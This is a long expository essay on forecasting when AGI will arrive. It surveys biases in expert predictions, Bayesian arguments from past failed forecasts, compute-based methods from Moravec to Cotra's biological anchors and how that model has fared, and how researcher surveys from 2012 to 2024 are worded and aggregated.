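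Optimism bias would make AGI researchers' predictions the earliest, other AI researchers' later and outsiders' the latest, and the table shows that order. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everybody else. A later forecasting tournament showed a similar gap. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, gave lower estimates than subject experts on most questions, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

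AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know something that outsiders don't, which would produce the same gradient. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people for years, and this collection consists mostly of single statements. Under the planning fallacy, a researcher's date would move earlier after she began working on AGI, while under self-selection it would already have been early. If she knew more, she should also forecast nearer milestones better than outsiders do.

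Bold claims are more likely to be published and repeated. If this distorts the record, public statements should give earlier dates than surveys of similar people, who can take part without having a striking opinion. AI Impacts made seven such comparisons. Three survey medians were 7, 11 and 23 years later than the matching public statements, one was two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the whole effect at less than a decade.

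Some of the optimism bias comes from how collectors record predictions. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original dataset listed Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. In another case, researchers had apparently asked a group whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The dataset recorded only the "within 70 years" answers, so it would contain 70-year forecasts even if most of the group disagreed.

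Armstrong suggested that predictions cluster around 20 years because that is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that the researcher is "safely retired" when the date passes. Forecasters who reasoned this way would keep predicting the same distance decade after decade, and AI Impacts found roughly that. Statements from before and after 2000 give similar distances, and the two curves never differ by more than about 15 percentage points. But retirement ought to make age matter as well, since a 35-year-old needs about 30 years to reach retirement and a 60-year-old needs only five. The missing correlation with age counts against this explanation too, at least in its literal form.

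Financial interests would produce a different pattern. People whose income or investors depend on an early date would give earlier dates than equally informed people with nothing at stake, and their dates might shift when they needed funds. The dataset doesn't record anyone's finances, and all 95 statements are older than OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can't use it to measure how much company leaders' interests affect the dates they give today.

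### Biases towards late dates

Forecasters can also give dates that are too late. AI has been through "winters", periods when funding and confidence fell after promises went unmet, and a researcher who predicted an early date during one risked looking foolish. If such caution had shifted the recorded predictions, researchers would have given later dates in public than in anonymous surveys, but AI Impacts' comparison suggests that they gave earlier ones.

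People who were cautious about AI may have given no date rather than a late one. A reader of Armstrong's write-up redrew his chart and saw a gap in the predictions between about 1978 and 1994, when confidence in AI was often low. The record also contains no predictions from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. Armstrong explains that pessimists of that era tended to call AI impossible, which gives no date to plot, so the record makes people of the time look more uniformly optimistic than they were.

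Forecasters may also err by assuming that recent slow progress will continue. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in their survey of the year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Forecasters who had already allowed for a fast year would not usually need to move their dates so far after one. This single jump is weak evidence of that error, because survey medians also depend on who replies, but some detailed forecasts for 2026 also turned out too slow.

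### Why experience teaches so little about AGI dates

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, hundreds of times a year, so they can soon correct a habit of overstating the odds. AI researchers find out just as quickly whether a program works, but they get almost no feedback on how long their field needs to reach a goal that nobody has reached.

Armstrong and Sotala drew on work by the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on when to trust expert judgement. Experts do well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts and analyse it objectively, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. They do badly at unique, unpredictable tasks with late feedback or none. Experts also do better when people expect some errors, and this is the only one of the favourable conditions that AGI forecasting clearly meets.

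Experts can predict some things well. AI Impacts notes that physicists predicted the Higgs boson and that chemists can predict how a reaction will turn out. Those predictions relied mostly on well-tested theory. Armstrong and Sotala draw a distinction that is more useful for AGI, between goals that need only "grind" (a lot of work and money) and goals that need an insight nobody has had yet. Project managers often estimate grind well, provided they aren't directly involved in the project. Video games, for example, often come out late, but seldom absurdly late.

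Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will settle such a problem, but they can state exactly what is missing. Nobody can list the insights that AGI still needs, or be sure that it needs any. The Fifth Generation project faced the same divide. It built its processors nearly on schedule but made no progress on common sense. Forecasters should give reasons to think that no insight is missing before they treat AGI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasts skip this step.

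Forecasters can create some feedback for themselves by splitting the problem into parts, building a model and checking it against existing data, or publishing predictions that can be tested within a year or two. Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly few forecasters did this.

### "They have always said 15 to 20 years"

Muehlhauser reports meeting the view that AI's history of hype should lower trust in today's forecasts. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) gives the newsroom version, in which the industry keeps promising vast breakthroughs around a corner that it never turns. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

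1. Since the 1950s, forecasters have said that AGI is 15 to 20 years away.
2. Every such forecast that has fallen due was wrong.
3. Today's forecasters reach their dates in the same way.
4. A method that has always been wrong will probably be wrong again.
5. So a forecast of AGI in 10 to 15 years deserves a heavy discount.

The claim that experts have always promised AGI within 20 years is exaggerated. Nearly two thirds of the 95 predictions fell outside the range of 16 to 25 years. The computer scientists who answered the 1972 survey gave a median of about 50 years, though the survey offered no choice between 20 and 50. The claim reflects the six public statements from before 1980, which were much more optimistic. All six predicted a shorter wait than the dataset's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times (½ to the sixth power).

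Every forecast that has fallen due was wrong, but these forecasts are a skewed sample because short forecasts fall due first. Suppose that three people in 1980 forecast 10, 20 and 60 years. By 2012 the first two had failed and the third was not yet due, so looking only at the failures would make the 1980 forecasts seem shorter than they were as a group. Armstrong and Sotala compared 15 failed predictions with the whole set, saw a similar pattern and suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Because failures are skewed towards short forecasts, they would resemble the full set only if newer forecasts differed from older ones. AI Impacts avoids this problem by directly comparing statements from before and after 2000. It finds forecasts of similar length in both periods,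 which is some support for the claim that forecasters' methods haven't changed.

Inferring future failure from past failure is the weakest step in the argument, because AGI can arrive only once. Until it does, every forecast of its arrival that falls due must fail, even if the method behind it was sound. For example, a forecaster might correctly believe that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. Her median forecast would be 20 years away, since the chance of 20 years passing without AGI is 0.966^20, or about one half. She would give the same 20-year median every year until AGI arrived, even though her odds were correct.

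But the reply doesn't cancel all of the evidence. If her 3.4% yearly chance had applied since the field began in 1956, the chance of going 70 years without AGI would be only about 9%. For a rival whose median was always a century away, it would be about 62%. Someone who found the two equally believable in 1956 should now favour the slower forecaster by about seven to one. This discount is real, but it rests on the single fact that AGI hasn't arrived, so fifteen failed forecasts don't make it fifteen times stronger. The discount also shrinks if the yearly chance was close to zero on the computers of 1975 and has grown since, because we can then learn little about the 2030s from the early decades of failure.

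A long wait without AGI can raise the chance that it arrives in the next few years. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how hopes should change as a search keeps failing. Suppose someone in 1950 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the eight decades up to the 2020s, and a 20% chance of never arriving. After seven decades without AGI, only the last 10% and the 20% for "never" remain. The chance that AGI arrives in the next decade has risen from 10% to 33% (10 out of the remaining 30), while the chance that it ever arrives has fallen from 80% to the same 33%.

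Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, worked out how large the discount should be. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. His method treats the yearly chance of success as fixed but unknown, so that each year of failure is a reason to lower the estimate. The simplest version, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts with a 50% chance in the first year of trying. The general formula is:

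chance of success in the next *m* years = *m* ÷ (*k* + *n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of years of failure so far, and *k* is larger if the goal seemed harder at the start. Laplace's rule sets *k* at 1. After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, it gives a chance of 16 ÷ 81, or about 20%, for the 16 years to 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule implies even odds of AGI in 1957, which nobody sensible would have given. If the chance in that first year was 1 in 300, *k* is 299 and the chance for those 16 years falls to about 4%. It would have been 5% with no failures, so 64 years of failure barely change the forecast for anyone who thought AGI very hard from the start.

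Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technologies, allowed for the growth in researchers and computing power, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. He concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to keep the estimate below 15% but cannot by itself justify one below 5%. His estimate starts from 2021 and deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are, so it is a starting point for a forecast and has to be adjusted for what has happened since.

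A failed prediction should count more against a forecaster the more confident she was. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years could make that forecast three times over 45 years and still have about an even chance of seeing no AGI (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 51%). If she gave it 90% each time, the chance of seeing no AGI would be one in a thousand. Very few of the 95 predictions came with a probability, so nobody can tell how badly most of them failed.

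## Dates calculated from computing power, from Moravec to Cotra

The long failure to build AGI is weaker evidence against building it soon if the computers of the time were too weak. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought they were too weak and that the arrival of intelligent machines depended mainly on hardware. He calculated a date using a method that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher Shane Legg and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra also used in their own versions. They estimated how much computation human-level intelligence needs, projected how much people would be able to afford each year, and found the year when the two meet, which gives a date without describing how the machine will work.

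### A retina, a brain and a $1,000 computer

Moravec got his exchange rate between brains and computers from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand its job fairly well, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina looks for edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The rest is multiplication:

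retina: 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

brain, about 100,000 times as large: 100 trillion instructions per second

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which roughly equalled Garry Kasparov, did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions per second while playing. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one-thirtieth efficient at chess, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

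In 1998 a typical AI program could use about 500 million instructions per second, which is 17.6 doublings short of 100 trillion. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, AI programs would have 100 trillion instructions per second in 2033, 2024 and 2015, respectively. He predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030, and he was about right. By the early 2020s, graphics cards costing around $1,000 could do roughly 100 trillion operations per second at the low precision that AI programs use.

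This was a date for hardware, though people often read it as a date for human-level AI. Moravec compared AI to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Moravec also blamed AI's early failures on a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI budgets shrank and more research groups shared them, so the typical AI program still ran at only about a million instructions per second, which he reckoned was barely enough for an insect. If he was right, the results from those thirty years are weak evidence of what the field can do on faster machines.

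Moravec's best argument for trusting the trend was that it had already outlasted experts' predictions of a slowdown. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers gave detailed reasons why chips could not shrink much further, but chips then improved faster than before. Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to take over in time. They did not, but conventional chips kept improving. He predicted the trend correctly even though he was wrong about what would sustain it, which is strong evidence that a forecaster can sometimes be right about a trend without knowing which technology will continue it.

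### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

Kurzweil put the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2020, and he allowed most of another decade for the software, which he hoped brain scans would help to supply. He has given 2029 as the date for human-level AI since 1999 and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Today's language models owe very little to brain scans, so he may still be right about the date despite being wrong about how the software would be developed.

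Legg has said that Kurzweil's writing persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. In 2009, the year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, he published a probability curve for the arrival of AGI. Its most likely year was about 2025 and its average about 2028, according to Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*. The average is later because the curve allows for AGI arriving decades after 2025 but not before 2009. By the end of 2011 he was giving even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he repeated that estimate in an interview about twelve years later, as Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* reports.

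Legg still gives even odds by 2028, but now for what he calls minimal AGI, an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after that. Without a similarly exact definition from 2011, nobody can tell whether his earlier forecast was for the same thing.

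Of the biases that might affect AGI researchers, self-selection fits Legg's record better than the planning fallacy does. He already believed that AGI was near when he founded a company to build it, and his date didn't move once he was running the company, whereas the planning fallacy should have moved it earlier. However, he is only one person, and he was already an AGI researcher before 2009.

### Cotra's biological anchors

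Moravec's figure was for running a human-level program. Training one, the process by which it learns, takes far more computation. Moravec foresaw this and imagined factory supercomputers that would learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into thousands of robots. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made training the centre of her forecast of transformative AI (TAI). She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

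The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Cotra gave most weight to the idea that such a model would run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person handles in a second. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain. A neural network of the 2020 type running on that much would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training is then:

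training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows with the number of parameters. Each data point is enough experience to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra called the length of that experience the effective horizon. A second is enough for a program that predicts the next word, but a program learning to run a long project might need months. Cotra said the effective horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty, with anything from one second to several years plausible. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much computation.

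Cotra split the possibilities into three horizon ranges and added three other comparisons with biology. The medians and weights come from a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Training needs as much compute as ... | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network with data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
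| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network with data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network with data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have used since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

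The medians alone differ by a factor of ten trillion. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the whole range, including the uncertainty around each median, covers more than 20 powers of ten.

Some of the numbers rest as much on judgement as on biology. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took more than that, and PaLM was not transformative. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times the brain's figure, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure would have implied that existing systems were already nearly transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

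### From required compute to a year

The second half of the report dealt with money and technology. Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which makes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From then on, three trends would close the gap:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the richest country's GDP.
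- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years.

The medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 75 million times the 2025 budget, or about 26 doublings. Falling prices contribute 0.4 doublings a year, rising spending 0.5 and better algorithms 0.4 (assuming the computation needed halves every 2.5 years). Together they give 1.3 doublings a year, or annual growth of about 2.5 times. At that rate, 26 doublings take 20 years, so the model becomes affordable in 2045. However, spending would reach its limit in about 2042, which would delay the date by another year and a half.

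If algorithms instead become three times as efficient every year, which is close to what researchers have since measured, that change alone adds nearly 1.2 doublings a year and brings the date forward from 2045 to 2035. The table repeats the calculation for three of the anchors, without the spending limit. In the last column, algorithms and physical compute together improve by a factor of 10.7 a year, the recent pace.

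| Anchor | Cotra's pace | Only algorithms faster | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (10³² FLOP) | 2038 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴ FLOP) | 2045 | 2035 | 2032 |
| Long horizon (10³⁷ FLOP) | 2051 | 2038 | 2035 |

The long horizon needs 100,000 times as much compute as the short one. Compute would take 13 years to grow that much at Cotra's pace, but only five at the recent pace. Faster growth therefore makes the forecast date depend less on how much compute AGI needs.

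Across all her anchors, Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. The median falls later than 2045 partly because she gave 40% of the weight to requirements above the medium anchor and only 30% to anchors below it. Her aggressive and conservative input settings gave medians of about 2040 and 2090.

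### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her dates moved earlier mainly because she had lowered the target. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought a model that automated most of the work of AI research would be enough, because it would speed up AI development and soon lead to the rest. The lower target also made short training horizons more plausible, since the first such model might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

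She also found that her starting figure for computation per dollar was almost ten times too low. In the calculation above, a correction of that size makes every date about two and a half years earlier. Forecasters had also underestimated progress on several AI tests, which she took as another reason to expect an earlier date.

Cotra acknowledged a bias in the other direction. A large revision would make her published forecast look unreasonable, so she had an incentive to move her date too slowly. She expected to change the date again.

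### Which assumptions failed

The forecast of physical computing power has held up well. Cotra's inputs implied a largest training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI found that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶, in February of that year. Computing power is still growing fast. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing capacity in those chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

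The model's error was in its forecast of algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares the model with later measurements. He calculates that effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7 times a year, where Cotra had expected about 3.6. (Her inputs for the years after 2025 imply only 2.5.) She was close on spending and chip prices. She did not account for companies training their models for longer, and she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when they improved by about 200%.

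Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading program of 2012, had halved every 16 months until 2019, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something so broad. Measured in doublings per year, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of her error and the study's figure for the rest. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research showed that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious savings, than on hard ones.

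Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four main components, she had spent "the least time thinking about" algorithmic progress. Most of her effort had gone into the anchors. An early critic who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and named algorithmic progress as an example, though his main target was Moore's Law. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. Ranges would have given more weight to early dates. The model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as those many forecasters now treat as typical.

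Alexander is too generous in concluding that correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast of about 2030, in line with current opinion. He relies on a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, who updated a related model by Tom Davidson that also lets AI speed up its own development. Faster growth by itself moved that model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He admitted such a guess was hard to ground in data.

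It is also too early to call Cotra's date wrong. Five years of measurements have refuted one of her inputs, but her date of 2052 is close to the 2050 median of the large expert panel in 2026, which uses a different definition.

The recent pace also cannot continue indefinitely. If the cost of the largest training run grows 2.5-fold each year from $1 billion in 2025, it approaches $100 billion in 2030 and passes $600 billion in 2032. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and then slows to Cotra's rate, the short-horizon anchor still comes within reach in 2030, but the medium-horizon anchor slips to 2037 and the long-horizon one to 2043. The size of the compute requirement then affects the date as much as it did in her original forecast.

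### Does enough computation amount to a design?

The oldest objection to the method is that a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and the amount of computation a brain uses doesn't show how to write one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, raised it against Cotra's forecast in a long essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He did not believe that brains or evolution showed how much compute AI would need, because he expected AI to work differently. He also expected new ideas to change the relation between compute and ability too much for any steady rate of algorithmic progress to describe. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, and Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, notes that Yudkowsky had offered a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

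A result from 2022 illustrates his worry. Cotra's report assumed that the data needed for training would grow more slowly than the number of parameters. DeepMind researchers then found that developers get the best model for a given amount of compute if data and parameters grow in proportion, which meant that the leading models of the time were too big and had been trained on too little text. Developers could now train better models with the same compute. Yet in Cotra's framework the finding implied a later date, because she had based the model's size on a comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. Several readers of her update objected that a more efficient way to train AI could hardly delay it.

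Defenders of the method reply that learning removes much of the need for a design. Moravec saw this happen in the 1990s. The first good programs for reading printed text relied on rules people wrote for the parts of each letter. Once computers were ten times faster, programs that learned the shapes from examples overtook them, and the same happened in speech recognition. Neural networks took this shift from design to learning much further. Many of the designs that succeeded after 2010 were decades old and had lacked only computing power. Since then, researchers have found scaling laws, regular curves that relate a model's predictive accuracy to its size, data and compute. A developer can extend the curve, buy the compute and expect a better model without knowing how the network will work internally.

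Scaling therefore works as an implicit plan in which developers train a larger model on more data, see what it can do, and repeat. Cotra put an 80% chance on the assumption behind this plan, that the methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI if developers scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount. Many AI researchers doubt this assumption. By 2022 she had become slightly more confident in it, since deep learning had not stalled in the intervening two years. Alexander makes the same point about the years to 2026, in which no change of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has occurred.

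A smaller change came around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This uses more computation per question, which Cotra's model did not include, and the trend in time horizons became steeper. Alexander thinks the change is too small to upset a calculation that covers twelve powers of ten. He may be right about the arithmetic, but some of the recent progress came from a new idea, which growth in computing power could not have produced by itself.

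Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the method. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions about how AI will be developed that the report does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he values the report for the limits it puts on timelines. Training one enormous model by brute force is an expensive way to get AI, and a cleverer method would get there sooner, so the date when someone could afford the brute-force method is a rough latest date. At the pace Cotra projects, even the evolution anchor's compute becomes affordable in the 2060s or 2070s. But that date is a limit only if the computation would produce AI. Evolution had a whole planet to select in, whereas a developer with 10⁴¹ FLOP would still have to decide what to compute.

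*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* objects that estimating the compute AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, admired the model but replaced the biological estimates with his own. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that dropping all but the most plausible one hardly changes the date. Both sides could be right about the arithmetic, but neither can show how much compute AGI needs, because nobody has built it. So far, only the other half of the calculation has been checked.

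### Scaling as a roadmap

The steps in scaling are specified, though they are all more of the same: more chips, more money, more data and better algorithms. The 80% assumption is that these steps would be enough, and no measurement has settled whether it is right. The third test gives a mixed result. Chipmakers and investors know how to provide more compute, at least until the cost becomes prohibitive, but a threefold improvement in algorithms each year depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Moravec was right to expect better chips without knowing which ones, and the regular pace of past discoveries is likewise a good reason to expect more of them, even though nobody knows how to produce them.

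On the fourth test, the method does better than any earlier forecast of human-level AI. Cotra published a number for each input, and within a few years critics had found the one that was furthest off. Outsiders can check how much compute developers have, but the method provides very little basis for predicting what AI should be able to do with it before it reaches human level. Cotra ran into this problem when trying to derive near-term predictions from her anchors. A model with as much computing power as a mouse should be about as capable as a mouse, but she had no idea how well a mouse could write code if it had been bred for that.

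## Surveys of AI researchers from 2012 to 2024

In surveys, AI researchers estimate directly when AGI will arrive, without first putting a number on every input as Cotra's model requires. Thousands have answered since 2012, and their answers show how near AGI feels to people who work on AI. But the dates change by decades depending on how the question is worded, and AI solved a famous mathematical problem in 2026, about 28 years before the typical researcher expected.

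### Asking for a date and a method separately

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people from two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the field's most cited authors. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31%) replied. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The respondents' median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

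The first of those dates has passed without HLMI, which was likely, since respondents gave it only a 10% chance by then. The later dates are somewhat too early as a summary of opinion, because Müller and Bostrom left out respondents who answered "never" instead of choosing a year. These were 4% of respondents for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. Participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040, the same as for the full sample. The median among the most cited authors was 2050.

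Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what it would take. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%), the main ingredients of today's language models, ranked lower. About a third chose methods that were still completely unknown.

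Respondents' choice of approach had no relevant correlation with the dates they forecast. If they had based their dates on a plan, those who favoured copying the brain in software should have given different years from those who favoured larger datasets. The test is rough because the sample was small and respondents could select several approaches, but it gives no sign that they based their dates on a plan.

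### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts has run the largest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading venues, initially two conferences and, since 2023, five conferences and a journal. Its definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asks separately about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

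The dates below come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The earlier stability may be misleading. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a date of 2060, close to the 2016 result. But people who had also answered in 2016 pushed their date back by 14 years, from 2062 to 2076.

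AI Impacts published the results of the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expectations moved earlier again.

### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts then combine thousands of these answers into one date in two steps.

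The first step is to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every year. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and rise towards 100%. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of a person's points but often misses the third. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, while the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Such errors distort individual forecasts badly, but Adamczewski found that using curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the overall result.

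The second step, combining the curves, matters more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year and reported the year in which that mean reached 50%. Adamczewski took the median instead. Three invented researchers show the difference:

| Chance of HLMI | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 2040 | 5% | 10% | 80% | 32% | 10% |
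| by 2080 | 20% | 95% | 99% | 71% | 95% |

A single confident optimist raises the mean in the early years and a single sceptic lowers it in the later ones, but how extreme their forecasts are doesn't affect the median. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, full automation and all four occupations in the survey. He preferred the median for convenience, but had very little confidence that it was the better method.

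When Adamczewski plotted people's probabilities of full automation of labour for 2080 and 2100, one large group was near zero and another near 100%. Neither method therefore gives a typical opinion on this question, since an average of 50% would describe almost nobody in either group.

Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and full-automation answers, since the two questions seem to be about nearly the same event and journalists mostly reported the earlier date. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Because 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, it is no better a guide to what researchers believe than 2047 or 2116. The spread is more informative, with the middle half of respondents giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

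### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts gives half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the years, and gives the other half fixed years and asks for the probabilities. People with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way. The table shows the median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting.

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for labour) |
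|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% |

Researchers were randomly given one of two versions of the survey, and the version partly determined the dates they gave. Those asked for a year typically gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically gave it only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and estimated that the 50% point was 17 years after the survey for the first group and 34 years for the second, or about 2040 and 2057. As of December 2026, 2040 is within the 10-to-15-year range, but 2057 is far outside it.

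The gap may arise partly because asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely encourages respondents to assume that it will come, though some entered enormous numbers of years. The other version lets a sceptic enter a low probability for every year. But the effect also appears for nearer and more ordinary milestones, such as automating the work of a retail salesperson, so doubt about whether HLMI is possible can't be the whole explanation.

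The gap between the 2023 dates for tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups.

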